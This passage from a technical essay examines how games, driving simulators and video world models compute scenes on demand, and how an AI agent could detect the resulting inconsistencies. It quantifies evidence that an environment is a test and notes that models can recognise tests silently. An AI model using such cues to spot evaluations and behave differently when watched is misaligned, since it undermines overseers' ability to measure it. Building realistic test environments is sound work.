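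Contradictions are harder to notice in crowds, because few observers remember each face in a street. Sunshine-Hill and Badler describe games that delete everyone in a distant area and create a set number of new people when the player comes back. They list several resulting faults but don't measure how often players notice them.

In one, an area is always crowded when the player arrives and then mysteriously empties. Suppose the engine places 30 people in a square on the agent's arrival, lets 4 more enter each minute and has each person stay for 3 minutes on average. The square can sustain only 4 × 3 = 12 people. If people leave at random, the average number after *t* minutes is

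*N*(*t*) = 12 + 18*e*^(−*t*/3),

which is about 19 after three minutes and 13 after ten. Real squares empty too, after a concert for instance, but not every time somebody arrives.

Designers can prevent the thinning by letting one person enter whenever another leaves, but a small area may then always contain exactly three people. In a real place with an average of three people who come and go independently, there would be exactly three only about 22% of the time. The chance of seeing exactly three on ten separate visits is about one in three million. No single visit would look unusual, so an agent would have to compare several visits to notice the rule.

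Some games also avoid planning routes by having pedestrians turn at random at each junction, so a player who follows one soon sees that it has no destination. On a square grid, a walker who goes left, right or straight on with equal chance is back at the starting corner after four blocks about 7% of the time. Someone walking to work would almost never do this. Cars in the racing game Midtown Madness 2 also turned at random, and the game replaced them as needed to keep traffic near the player. Grand Theft Auto IV made some turns more likely than others and removed hidden characters from memory. According to Sunshine-Hill and Badler, such crowds look realistic as a whole, but individuals behave unrealistically over time.

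CARLA has similar traffic. Its autopilot cars choose a direction randomly at junctions and have no destination, so a car that the agent follows never arrives anywhere. Freezing distant cars without moving them would also slowly empty the roads, as it did with the bouncing balls, because cars would drive out of the active area and none would drive in. CARLA can therefore move dormant cars back near the agent, for example between 25 and 700 metres away. A distinctive van that the agent left behind might then turn up ahead of it. The setting controls only the distance, so a builder should check separately that cars don't appear in front of the camera.

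Such faults can also return after a builder has removed them. The right rate of entry depends on the street layout and walking speed, and Sunshine-Hill and Badler warn that a trick that looks right early in development may fail once designers change the world. To prevent contradictions when the player quickly looks back, they keep the people in each area in the simulation after it leaves the view, until all of them would have moved on. The engine can freeze these people meanwhile and advance them only if the player looks back.

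### Replacing things with a statistical summary

The engine can also store probabilities instead of a particular state, and draw a new state from them when the agent returns. Chenney and Forsyth used this method for a fairground ride called the Tilt-A-Whirl, in which seven cars spin freely as they travel around a hilly track. The motion is chaotic: when they simulated two cars with almost the same starting position and spin, the difference between them was unpredictable after three hills, or about nine seconds. A viewer who looks away for longer than that can't know which way a car should be facing, so the engine can pick any position that the running ride would typically produce.

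The time saved depended on how long objects stayed out of view. With a fixed camera, the time spent computing motion fell by a factor of about ten, and with a slowly moving camera by a factor of five. With the camera attached to one of the whirling cars, it fell by a factor of only about 1.5, because the other rides kept coming back into view before what the viewer knew about their motion was out of date.

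In the candle example, the exact folds of the curtain become unpredictable within seconds, so the engine can choose them at random. The candle's height remains predictable for hours, so the engine should calculate it. It can then decide at random whether there has been a fire, with a 40% chance of "yes". If the builder guessed 10% instead, unburnt curtains would be 1.5 times as common as they should be. The engine must also store the result once the robot has seen it, or a burnt curtain could be whole again on the next visit.

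The same method, by Sunshine-Hill and Badler, keeps streets from emptying after the player arrives and from always holding the same number of people. It draws the number of people on each street from the distribution that a full simulation would produce, and it randomizes the gaps between new arrivals. When a player follows someone, the method invents a destination for that person that fits what the player has already seen.

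### Interactions that get lost

Even an engine that handles each object correctly can go wrong where objects affect each other. Let *c* be the state of the candle and *k* that of the curtain. In the full simulation, each one's next state depends on both:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*c*ₜ, *k*ₜ) and *k*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*k*ₜ, *c*ₜ).

If the engine catches up each object separately, *F* uses only *c* and *G* uses only *k*, which is correct only if neither object affects the other. Short steps don't solve this, because the engine could still compute all 600 seconds of the candle and then all 600 seconds of the curtain, and the curtain would never touch the flame. If the curtain's calculation can look up the candle, the curtain can catch fire, but it still can't knock the candle over, because the engine has already finished computing the candle's 600 seconds.

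Drawing related events independently causes a similar error. Suppose a smoke alarm in the room goes off whenever the curtain burns and keeps ringing until someone resets it. The robot should then find the curtain burnt and the alarm ringing on the same 40% of returns. If the engine draws the two independently, the robot finds a burnt curtain with a silent alarm on 24% of returns, and an intact curtain with a ringing alarm on another 24%. Almost half of all returns therefore have a combination that would be rare in a real room. A builder who checks the curtain and the alarm separately will miss the error, because each has the right frequency.

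Chenney and Forsyth met this problem in a simulated bumper car ride. After an absence, the engine drew a new position for each of the 12 cars separately, which sometimes put two cars in the same place. If the absence was short, they moved overlapping cars apart on the assumption that any collision would have ended in a rebound. If it was long, they redrew a car's position until it fitted. They judged the long-absence results "qualitatively indistinguishable" from a full simulation, which is plausible because a bumper car collision leaves no lasting mark. The repair wouldn't work for the candle and the curtain, where one second of contact permanently changes the room.

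In CARLA, a dormant traffic light could wake in a state that doesn't match its controller's. The code first sets the light to the controller's current state, but then restores the state the light had when it became dormant. If the controller has changed state in the meantime, the light could show green while the controller is at red.

A builder can avoid many of these errors by grouping objects that affect each other and freezing or advancing them together. The candle, the curtain and the alarm would then share one clock and one calculation. Deciding where a group ends is difficult, because a fire can spread to the next room and a car can reach the next town. Minecraft uses chunk borders as the boundary, and according to a report on Mojang's bug tracker, redstone circuits, the game's version of electrical wiring, break where the loaded chunks end.

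## When on-demand computation cannot be told from full computation

The candle that never gets shorter and the silent smoke alarm are detectable because a full simulation would rarely or never produce them. If a shortcut causes no such difference, the agent has nothing to find. More exactly, on-demand computation is undetectable if, for every way the agent may act, it gives the same distribution of observation histories as full computation. Let *π* be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing each action from what it has seen so far, and let *h* be a whole history of observations and actions. The condition is then

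P(*h* | full, *π*) = P(*h* | on-demand, *π*) for every *π* and every *h*.

The condition compares distributions because two runs of the same full simulation can differ by chance. It covers every policy because one agent may be able to detect a shortcut that another cannot. For example, a driving agent that never turns back cannot detect that the traffic behind it has frozen.

On-demand computation is compared here with full computation of the same simulation, not with the real world. If water flows wrongly in a simulated kitchen, a perfect on-demand version reproduces the wrong flow, and an agent may recognise the simulation by it. If the two versions cannot be told apart, the builder knows only that computing on demand adds no further sign of a simulation.

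### A table filled in as it is read

Cryptographers use the same condition, and their standard example is a table of random numbers too large to store. With 128-bit labels, the table has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ entries. In the textbook *The Joy of Cryptography*, Rosulek (2021) explains how a program can start with an empty table. When someone asks for an entry, the program draws and stores a number if it hasn't already done so, then returns the stored number. This method, called lazy sampling, changes when the program draws the numbers but not their probabilities.

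Suppose a test environment has 1,000 drawers, each containing one of six objects with equal probability. A full simulation fills them all at the start, and a lazy one fills each drawer when the agent first opens it. The agent opens drawer 12, then drawer 700, then drawer 12 again, and finds a key, a pen and the same key. The probability of this sequence is 1/6 × 1/6 × 1 = 1/36 in both versions. If the lazy program did not store the contents, the probability would be 1/216. In five cases out of six, the agent would find a different object on reopening drawer 12, which never happens in the full version.

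Metere and Dong (2023), in *A Direct Lazy Sampling Proof Technique in Probabilistic Relational Hoare Logic*, compare a stored value to a coin lying heads up on a pub table. Nobody who finds it can tell whether someone tossed it or placed it that way. They study pairs of programs through a guessing game in which a coin flip decides which program answers an observer's questions, and the observer then guesses which one it was. The observer's advantage is the difference between how often it names the first program when the first is answering and how often it names the first when the second is answering. Metere and Dong proved that this advantage is exactly zero for two programs that draw the same random values at different times, whatever the observer asks and in whatever order.

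The drawers are an easy case because the contents of one don't depend on the others. When details do depend on each other, the program must draw each new one from its distribution given everything the agent has already seen. The probabilities then multiply to the correct total:

P(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × P(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂).

In principle, any world that a builder could simulate in full therefore has an exact on-demand version, but computing the conditional probabilities is difficult.

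Suppose a guard starts at the office door and each minute walks one door left or right along a corridor, at random. After ten minutes the agent sees the guard eight doors to the right, which means nine steps right and one left. The agent then opens the security recording for minute five, when the guard must have been three or five doors to the right, with equal probability. A program that drew the earlier position without regard to the later one would have an 81% chance of contradicting what the agent saw. *Local Access to Random Walks* (2021) addresses this problem for walks on large networks, with algorithms that give a walker's position at any requested time and keep the joint distribution of the positions close to that of a true random walk.

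### Objects too large to write down

What an agent has seen often limits the rest of the world in less obvious ways. *Local-Access Generators for Basic Random Graph Models* (Biswas, Rubinfeld and Yodpinyanee, 2017) describes how to generate huge random networks piece by piece. Suppose an agent in a social network goes through Anna's friends in numerical order and sees person 10, then person 25. Persons 11 to 24 are therefore not Anna's friends, so if the agent later opens person 17's profile, Anna must not be in the list of friends, although no earlier page mentioned person 17. The generator has to keep track of all these exclusions without spending time on each one. The paper requires every answer to fit a single network, even if the person asking knows how the generator works and which random numbers it has already used.

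In *On the Implementation of Huge Random Objects*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Nussboim (2009) ask more generally which random objects an efficient program can imitate. They call an imitation "perfect" if it has exactly the right distribution. It is "close" if no observer limited to a feasible number of questions can tell it from the real object, even with unlimited computing power. It is "pseudo" if this is guaranteed only when the observer's computing time is also limited.

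Suppose a simulated company gives every customer a unique random number. The environment could draw each number independently when the agent opens the record, which risks creating duplicates. With 128-bit numbers, the chance of any duplicate among a million records is about 10⁻²⁷, so this closely imitates generating all the numbers in advance. With 32-bit numbers, an agent that reads 10,000 records has about a 1% chance of finding a duplicate, and one that reads 100,000 has about a 69% chance. The builder therefore has to make the numbers long enough for the longest run the agent might make.

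Goldreich and colleagues add a second requirement, truthfulness, which means that every object the imitation can produce must be one the original could have produced. Independently drawn customer numbers never meet this requirement, however long they are, because duplicates remain possible. A violation can matter even if the agent can't detect it. If an environment generates a road network street by street, the network may look right on every drive and still leave one town with no road to it. An agent with a delivery for that town would fail, and the builder might blame the agent. Truthfulness also matters when a later observer can examine more of the object than the first could, such as a model that reads the whole customer database.

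Their imitations also can't keep notes on earlier answers, so every answer must follow from random numbers fixed at the start. A builder can do this with a pseudorandom function, which turns a short secret key and a label (the drawer number, say) into a random-looking value. The environment then needs to store only what the agent changed, not what it saw, and the order in which the agent opens the drawers doesn't matter. The result is no longer perfectly equal to a table of random numbers, but telling them apart would require breaking the function.

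### How fast the evidence builds up

When the two distributions differ, the best an agent can do with a history is to choose the version under which that history is more likely. If both versions were equally likely at the start, it is right with probability (1 + *δ*)/2, where

*δ* = ½ Σ |P(*h* | full) − P(*h* | on-demand)|, summed over all histories *h*.

This *δ* is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no history in common. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as exactly how much the best test reduces the sum of the error rates in the two cases, compared with uninformed guessing. Since an agent can choose what to investigate, the relevant *δ* is the one for its most revealing policy.

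Lanzenberger and Maurer prove in *Coupling of Random Systems* that this best advantage can also be read as a probability of failure. If it is 1%, we can think of the two systems as identical in 99% of runs. Suppose an environment loses the contents of a drawer in 1% of its runs and is otherwise exact. Even the best agent will correctly identify the version at most 50.5% of the time, although it may be certain in a faulty run.

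A small difference that recurs in every observation calls for another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *L*(*x*) is the probability of observation *x* with the shortcut and *F*(*x*) its probability in the full simulation, the divergence is

*D*(*L* ‖ *F*) = Σ *L*(*x*) ln[*L*(*x*) / *F*(*x*)].

When the shortcut is in use, each observation raises the log odds by *D* on average, so *n* independent observations raise them by an average of *nD*. The agent multiplies its prior odds by the accumulated likelihood ratio, as it would with any other sign of a test environment.

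The two measures can give very different results. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, point out that the KL divergence becomes infinite when one distribution allows something the other rules out, however rarely it happens. The environment with the lost drawer has an infinite KL divergence but a *δ* of at most 0.01. A builder learns more from *δ* when failures are rare, and more from the KL divergence when every observation is slightly biased.

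Take the game area that always contains exactly three people. In a full simulation with independent arrivals and an average of three, the 22% chance of exactly three comes from the Poisson distribution:

P(3) = *e*⁻³ × 3³ / 3! ≈ 0.224.

The shortcut gives three every time, so each independent visit that finds three favours the shortcut by 1/0.224, or about 4.5 to 1. Four such visits favour it by about 400 to 1. An agent that initially gave the shortcut a 1% probability would then give it 80%.

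| Independent visits, all with three people | Odds for the shortcut | *δ* | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 0.776 | 88.8% |
| 2 | 20 to 1 | 0.950 | 97.5% |
| 4 | about 400 to 1 | 0.997 | 99.9% |

The visits must be far enough apart for the number of people to have changed. If people stay for three minutes on average and the agent looks again after ten seconds, a full simulation would still show three people 74% of the time, so seeing three again favors on-demand computation by only about 1.35 to 1.

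The agent must also know the true distribution. If it mistakenly believes that the area is a shop with three assistants who are nearly always there, and expects exactly three people 90% of the time, finding three people on each of four visits gives odds of only 1.5 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Conversely, an agent that expected a Poisson count in a real shop with three assistants would, after the same four visits, wrongly arrive at odds of 400 to 1 in favour of a simulation.

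### Inventing a destination for a passer-by

Sunshine-Hill and Badler try to meet the condition for a whole city with their crowd method. They start from a full simulation in which every inhabitant walks the shortest route to a building, stays there for a random time, and then chooses another destination. Some trips are round trips, and some people have a fixed home. The method uses these rules to calculate in advance the probability that a random inhabitant is on a given stretch of pavement.

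When a street comes into view, the method places people on each stretch, and their number follows the binomial distribution implied by this probability, which is very nearly Poisson. The gaps between new arrivals follow an exponential distribution, as they would if arrivals were independent. At this stage each pedestrian has a position and a direction but no reason for being there.

A pedestrian needs a reason for their trip only when the player follows them, blocks their way or otherwise takes an interest. The method then draws an origin and a destination, which Sunshine-Hill and Badler call an alibi. Suppose the player sees a woman walking north along Mill Street. In the full simulation, 50% of trips go to the office, 30% to the restaurant and 20% to her home, but the shortest route to the office doesn't use Mill Street. The office is therefore ruled out, and the restaurant should have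 a probability of 60% and her home 40%. If she then turns into a lane that leads only to her home, the restaurant is ruled out too.

The 400 buildings make 160,000 pairs of origin and destination, and a table of their probabilities for all 1,200 stretches of pavement would have up to 192 million entries. The method avoids building this table by using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two probabilities. It starts with one pair and repeatedly proposes a nearby alternative. If the alternative is more probable, the algorithm moves to it. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, adjusted if it proposes some moves more often than others. On Mill Street it would always accept a move from "home" to "restaurant", but would accept the reverse move only two times in three. In the long run it spends 60% of its steps on "restaurant", which is the correct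 share.

Sunshine-Hill and Badler tested the method on a city with about 400 buildings and 20,000 inhabitants, about 80% of them indoors at any time. The precomputed data took about 52 kilobytes. Drawing the people on a street took under 0.1 milliseconds, and generating an alibi took about 9 milliseconds, which the engine can spread over hundreds of frames. They stopped the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm after 500 steps, when the KL divergence from the correct probabilities seemed small enough.

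They estimate that a player would have to analyse hundreds or thousands of pedestrians to notice the difference, which they say players don't usually do. They didn't test this on players. An AI agent with a long memory might well analyse that many. If each alibi added an average of 0.01 to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of on-demand computation, a thousand alibis would turn even odds into about 22,000 to 1.

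The method also depends on having a full simulation simple enough to analyse. In the tested version, people choose their goals independently, so friends never arrange to meet, and nobody's habits depend on the time of day. Sunshine-Hill and Badler explain how to add daily routines and different kinds of people. Crowding is harder to add because it slows people down, which changes how many are on each street. With crowding, the equations may have no solution in some contrived cases. The precomputed probabilities would also be wrong if the player burned down a restaurant. The method follows people for only a limited time after they leave the view, so an agent that watched someone go home and waited outside the next morning might never see that person again.

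### Where the equality breaks

Forgetting is the simplest failure, and it becomes more likely as an agent explores more and the record grows. Builders can safely delete an old entry only if the agent can never check it again, including through its notes, photographs and saved files.

If each new detail comes from a distribution within *ε* of the correct one, *δ* can grow to as much as *nε* after *n* details. With an error of 0.0001 per detail, the best agent could guess correctly up to 55% of the time after 1,000 details. When language models generate the details, a builder can estimate *δ* directly, for instance before replacing a model with a cheaper version. Price and colleagues show that, for texts of *n* tokens (word pieces), this takes on the order of *n*/*ε*² queries if the models reveal their exact probabilities, where *ε* is now the permitted error of the estimate. For texts of 1,000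 tokens and an error of 0.05, that is about 400,000 queries, times a constant. The method needs far more queries if the models return only sampled words.

Two agents can expose an environment by comparing what they see, even if it looks consistent to each of them alone. Suppose both open drawer 12 at the same moment, and separate copies of the program each pick its contents at random from six equally likely objects. Each agent will see the same object whenever it looks again, but the two agents' objects will match only one time in six. A single agent can find the same kind of mismatch if it reaches a file through two tools. To prevent this, the copies need to share either a record or a secret key.

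The proofs don't cover timing. Metere and Dong's observer receives only the answers, and Lanzenberger and Maurer's measure is deliberately independent of how efficient a system is. A lazy program may take longer to open a drawer the first time than the second, because it has to generate the contents. If the agent has a clock, the delay is part of what it observes, so the two versions must also match in timing.

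If delays are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of about 10 milliseconds, and on-demand computation adds 2 milliseconds on average, the divergence per response is 2² / (2 × 10²) = 0.02. About 230 responses would then give typical odds of 100 to 1, even though no single delay looks unusual. To hide the difference, a builder can delay every answer by a fixed time that covers the slowest computation, or stop the agent's clock while the program works. Neither method helps if real systems have the variation it removes. Ordinary computers also tend to read a file more slowly the first time, so a slow first opening alone may not indicate on-demand computation.

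### Content that a hash has already fixed

Sometimes the correct conditional distribution exists but no computer can sample from it. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint is quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to find a file that has a given fingerprint. Functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse are called one-way functions.

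Suppose a simulated download page shows the hash of an installer that the environment has not yet written. Any file the environment writes later has about a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching that hash, so an agent that checks the download, as careful programmers do, will find the mismatch. Real downloads also fail this check when they are damaged or tampered with, but rarely.

Full computation writes the file first and then computes its hash. On-demand computation is impossible here only because it shows the hash first and must then produce a file that matches. Goldreich and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If one-way functions exist, then no efficient program can imitate certain objects, such as one that reverses a one-way function on request. A test builder can avoid the problem by writing the file before showing its hash. The same applies to password hashes, digital signatures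 and the identifiers of saved versions in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. The builder can still leave other content until the agent asks for it, provided that nothing already shown depends on it.

An agent may also start with information that constrains what it should later observe. Dodis, Jain and colleagues, in *How to Simulate Random Oracles with Auxiliary Input*, study observers who know something about a random table before they query it. If an observer knows that two particular entries are equal, it will almost certainly detect a program that draws them independently. They solve this by fixing the whole table in advance with a short key and deriving the observer's prior information from that table.

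A language model's knowledge from training resembles this prior information. A model that remembers the hash of a well-known software release, or the exact text of a licence, can check an imitation against it. The repair of Dodis and colleagues isn't available here, because the test builder usually can't change what the model has already learned. The builder has to supply the real file or choose something the model can't know.

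### Bostrom's rerun

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for on-demand computation in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He asked whether an advanced civilisation would have enough computing power to simulate all of human history. He argued that it wouldn't need to compute the microscopic structure of everything, because it could track what people believe and fill in the detail when someone was about to look through a microscope. If someone noticed an anomaly anyway, the simulation's director could edit that person's brain, or rewind the simulation a few seconds and rerun it in a way that avoided the problem.

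A test builder has an advantage over Bostrom's director. An AI agent observes its surroundings only through images or tool results that the environment sends it, so the builder can tell when the agent is about to look without monitoring its thoughts. The builder can also easily return the agent to an earlier point by saving and restoring its memory.

Knowing when to go back is harder. Bostrom assumes that the director can tell when someone has noticed an anomaly, but language models can recognise a test without mentioning it. An agent may also notice gradually. In the area with three people, the evidence comes from several visits, and rerunning the last few seconds leaves the earlier visits in the agent's memory. If a hash doesn't match, the director would have to go back to before the hash appeared, which might be hours earlier.

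Bostrom made an exception for machines that use unobserved microscopic processes to produce results people can check, and computers were his main example. He thought that a simulation might have to represent computers continuously, down to their individual logic elements, and that an advanced civilisation would easily have the computing power to do so. A software agent works nearly all the time with programs, files, hashes and other things of this kind. His argument therefore supports on-demand computation more strongly in a simulated landscape than in a simulated computer network, particularly if the builder has an ordinary budget.

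Even a rerun that left no trace in the agent's memory could bias the measurement. Suppose an agent double-checks its work in 20% of runs and notices a contradiction in half of those. If the builder repeats each run in which the agent notices a contradiction until it notices none, double-checking will appear in only 11% of the final runs (10 of every 90), and the agent will seem less careful than it is.

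## Learned worlds that generate each view

The lazy drawer program was exact because it stored every object it had shown. Video world models also make up a place when the agent first looks at it, but most of them store only earlier pictures of it. When the agent turns back, the view depends on how the network uses those pictures.

### From recent frames to the next ones

*Matrix-Game 3.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive model that a user steers with a keyboard and mouse. An encoder compresses the video into latents, grids of numbers that each summarise a few frames. In each round, the network receives four latents from the most recent frames, five from earlier in the session and ten filled with random noise, plus the user's key presses and mouse movements. It removes the noise in a few steps, and a decoder turns the result into pictures. The next round uses the last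 of the new latents as its most recent ones.

The network learns this from recorded video. If *x* is the true continuation and *ε* is random noise, training mixes them in a proportion *k* between 0 and 1:

*x*ₖ = (1 − *k*)*x* + *kε*.

Given this mixture, the earlier frames and the actions, the network must predict *ε* − *x*, the direction from the picture to the noise. To generate a new continuation, the software starts from pure noise (*k* = 1) and moves against the predicted direction until *k* = 0. Different noise gives different continuations, so each new stretch of video is a random draw from

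P(next frames | recent frames, retrieved frames, actions).

The state *s*, which an ordinary engine updates at every step, doesn't appear in this formula. *From Pixels to States* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the game *Black Myth: Wukong*. When the player presses the attack key, the engine checks the character's stamina and whether the enemy is vulnerable, works out the damage, and only then draws the result. A video model generates new frames directly from the key press and the recent frames. A blow that should kill a weakened enemy may only wound a healthy one, so if nothing in the picture shows the enemy's health, the model lacks the information to reliably draw the right outcome.

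A builder can usually stop an engine from freezing distant rooms by changing a setting. Most video world models have no such setting, because the network outputs only the camera's view. Li and colleagues also describe less common designs that carry a compact summary of the world, or a 3D version of it, from step to step.

### Two ways to get a return wrong

Suppose a robot turns on the tap over an empty sink, fetches a plate and looks back 20 seconds later. The tiles behind the sink should look the same, and the water should be higher. A world model can fail by changing the tiles or by leaving the water level unchanged.

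If the network has a stored frame of the sink from before the robot turned away, it can copy the tile pattern instead of inventing a new one. But the sink is empty in that frame, so copying it also gives the wrong water level. Without the frame, the network might have produced the wrong tiles but a plausibly half-full sink. Li and colleagues give the example of a player who demolishes a building, which the model may restore from memory on the next visit.

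In their survey of the field, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that a store of unchanging pictures passes a test that only checks whether places stay the same, even when the world should have changed.

### Revisits in WorldProbe

*WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten world models, some from mid-2026, preserve places during sessions of up to three minutes. A camera path fixed in advance can't respond to what a model generates, so in 164 cases an AI agent steered the camera towards a goal, such as following a corridor or inspecting a room from several sides. The agent chose each movement after receiving the latest frames.

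To score memory, software estimated the camera's path from the pictures, since a world model may not follow movement commands exactly. It then chose up to five spots at least 3 metres apart and collected views of each at least 8 seconds apart. A vision-language model (VLM) rated from 0 to 10 how well the views agreed in scene, layout, objects and texture. The ten world models' average scores ranged from 3.78 to 6.53. When the camera simply looked away and back, the models often kept the rough layout but lost the texture. When it returned from a new direction, they often showed an entirely different scene.

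The VLM also rated "evolution", meaning how plausibly objects and scenes changed over the session, with averages from 2.51 to 5.17. Matrix-Game 2.0, which had no long-term memory, scored 4.01 for memory and 3.56 for evolution. Version 3.0, which retrieves old frames, scored 6.31 and 3.29. These scores are consistent with replayed frames preserving places and suppressing change, but the evidence is weak because the versions differ in other ways and the evolution score also covers changes in plain view. Both scores rose between the two versions of another model, LingBot-World, so better memory doesn't have to mean less plausible change.

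An agent might not even need to turn back to detect a generated world, because objects in it can get steadily more misshapen, which doesn't usually happen in footage from a real camera. The VLM's ratings of individual frames fell by 0.015 to 0.093 points a second, depending on the model. At those rates, ratings would fall by about 1 to 5.6 points on the ten-point scale over a one-minute episode.

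### Change behind the camera's back

Benchmarks of off-screen change start a process, hide it for a while and then check how far it has progressed. STEVO-Bench, by Ma and colleagues, has 225 such tasks, with processes such as a match burning, a tyre being pumped up or a row of dominoes falling. The camera turns away and back if the model accepts camera commands; otherwise, the prompt specifies that an obstacle blocks the camera or the lights go out.

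Each video goes through five separate VLM checks. Two confirm that the process started and that the view was blocked, and a video that fails either is excluded. The other three test whether the process advanced while hidden, whether it obeyed physics and whether the scene stayed coherent. A video succeeds only if it passes all three.

| Model | Process advanced | Scene stayed coherent | Passed all three checks |
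|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4% | 66.5% | 8.7% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1% | 69.7% | 8.1% |
| Genie 3 | 2.9% | 27.3% | 0% |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0% | 88.2% | 0% |
| Gen3C | 0% | 82.4% | 0% |

Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro generate video from a prompt, and the other three accept camera commands. The two models with the most coherent scenes never advanced the hidden process. Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro did far better when the process stayed in view, so they could often show how it should continue.

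Ma and colleagues suspect the training data. Videos with elaborate camera movements are often computer-generated tours of places where nothing happens, so a model may learn that the world stands still when the camera moves. Motion in the scene can also affect the camera. In one clip, the user steered right while a rocket took off, but the camera drifted upwards after the rocket. VMem, a model with a memory module, reproduced the first frame quite accurately but didn't continue the process. Ma and colleagues looked at VMem only through examples, because its images broke down whenever the camera turned.

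WRBench, by Lu and colleagues, scores whether an object reappears after leaving view separately from whether it reappears in the correct state. It covers 9,600 videos from 23 models, in which something may move, change in place, do both or do neither. Only 2,073 videos could be scored for what happened out of view. In many of the others, the subject never left the picture. Models that receive only a text prompt tend to keep the camera on the subject, and Hailuo 2.3, one of the best at depicting visible events, produced a usable departure and return in 6.3% of its videos.

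For the videos that qualified, a VLM answered yes-or-no questions about the object. The score is the average probability it gave to the correct answers. Most models scored around 0.6 for the object's state on return. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan-Fun 2.1 scored 0.62, while the 1.3-billion-parameter version scored 0.66.

Changes in place, such as folding or tipping over, were harder than movements. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model can keep track of a moved object's new position relative to its surroundings, but that an object that changes in place has no new position to track. The water in the sink also changes in place.

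A third benchmark, MemoBench, requires an object that changed out of view to come back in its new state, according to Wu and colleagues.

### Where did the car go?

All these scores depend on a VLM's judgement of pictures. In *World Observer*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2026) argue that a VLM can assess whether an object's return looks natural but can't verify where the object went. When both the camera and a car are moving, the car's position in the picture doesn't directly show how far it has travelled. The team asked a VLM questions in the style of these benchmarks about two faulty videos. In one, an object had stopped while out of view, but the VLM described its motion as consistent. In the other, a car came back on a path that didn't fit its earlier motion, but the VLM described the path as logical and continuous.

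Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate. Ma and colleagues compared their checks with human annotators. On whether the hidden process had advanced, the VLM agreed with a person about 80% of the time, slightly more often than two people agreed with each other. But the annotators also had only the pictures, so this comparison doesn't answer the objection in cases where distances matter.

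Choi and colleagues measure the distance instead. Software outlines the object, estimates its depth and computes its position in metres just before it leaves the view and just after it returns. If *d* is the resulting displacement and *r* the correct one, both with a length and a direction, the score is

max(0, *d*·*r* / max(|*d*|, |*r*|)²).

Suppose a car should travel 12 metres while the agent looks elsewhere. If the car reappears exactly 12 metres along its path, the score is 1. If it has moved only 3 metres in the right direction, the score is 3 × 12 / 12² = 0.25, and if it hasn't moved, the score is 0.

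This measure doesn't track changes such as water rising in a sink or a match burning down, and errors in the depth estimate affect every score. It also compares the car's movement with a single correct path. If a pedestrian could plausibly turn either way, the score drops when they take a different street from the one in that path, even though an agent would find nothing odd about it.

### What the remedies cost

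**Retrieval by camera position.** Matrix-Game 3.0 stores the camera's position and direction with each frame. For a new view *i*, it retrieves the old frame *j* with the largest overlap

*s*(*i*, *j*) = volume visible in both views / volume visible in view *i*.

The faster version of the search scatters random points through the new view and counts how many lie inside the old one. The search still takes longer as the session grows, because there are more frames to compare. The formula also ignores walls, so a frame from the next room could score highly if the camera pointed the same way. Even the right frame shows only how the place looked at the time. To generate 40 frames a second, the system uses eight graphics processors for the network and a ninth for decoding.

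**Stored 3D structure.** Gen3C builds a 3D record of the scene and projects it into each new view. In WRBench it brought the object back in a checkable form in 73% of videos, the highest share of any model, though unlike many of the others it had a source video to work from. Among the systems Lu and colleagues compared, it also had the largest gap between its scores for objects that had moved (0.711) and objects that had changed in place (0.559). The record takes more memory as the explored area grows, and errors in the estimated geometry persist. Some systems leave moving things out of the record, which prevents a walking person from appearing twice but doesn't help when a building has changed.

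**Explicit off-screen paths.** *WorldCraft* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the user click on an object and draw its path. The software estimates the object's depth, converts the drawing into positions in the scene and calculates where the object belongs in each later view, including while the camera points elsewhere. When the camera returns, the software blocks access to frames from just before the object left, because they would pull it back to its old place. It keeps other frames so that the object and its surroundings still look right.

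Gu and colleagues tested this on 50 videos of about ten seconds each. With the original memory, the object's position error on return was 48.20. Blocking the outdated frames reduced it by 27%, to 35.11. The object also looked less like itself after a longer absence, and they only tested absences of up to four chunks (the short segments in which the model generates video). The main drawback is that somebody has to supply the path. A test builder can do this for a delivery van due at noon, but hardly for a ball the agent kicks, and a path can't describe a sink filling up.

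World Observer generates a 360-degree panoramic video alongside the agent's view. The two videos share information at each moment, so a dog that walks out of the agent's view keeps walking in the panorama, and the agent's view can pick it up from there. World Observer therefore largely gives up on-demand computation for the area the panorama covers. To limit the extra computation, the panorama has a low resolution and adds only about a quarter as much data as the agent's view. The system needs a panorama of the scene to start from, and a single panorama can't show what is behind a wall. Choi and colleagues also have a version that uses several panoramas, but they trained it only on simulated street scenes because synchronised recordings of this kind are scarce.

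On simulated scenes, the panorama raised the displacement score from 0.387 to 0.531. The share of objects that left and returned correctly fell from 67% to 58%, but adding a second observer raised it to 72%. The clips had only 77 frames, so these results are weak evidence about an agent that comes back after ten minutes.

Results from another benchmark, WRBench, are less encouraging for designs meant to handle changes outside the view. It included two earlier designs of this kind. LiveWorld, which continues generating moving things while they are out of view, scored 0.600 for the state of returning objects, below Gen3C's overall 0.640. HyDRA, which keeps a memory of moving subjects, had the lowest score of all 23 models, 0.445. These scores are again VLM judgements, and no study has run all the remedies on the same test.

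### Robots and agents in generated worlds

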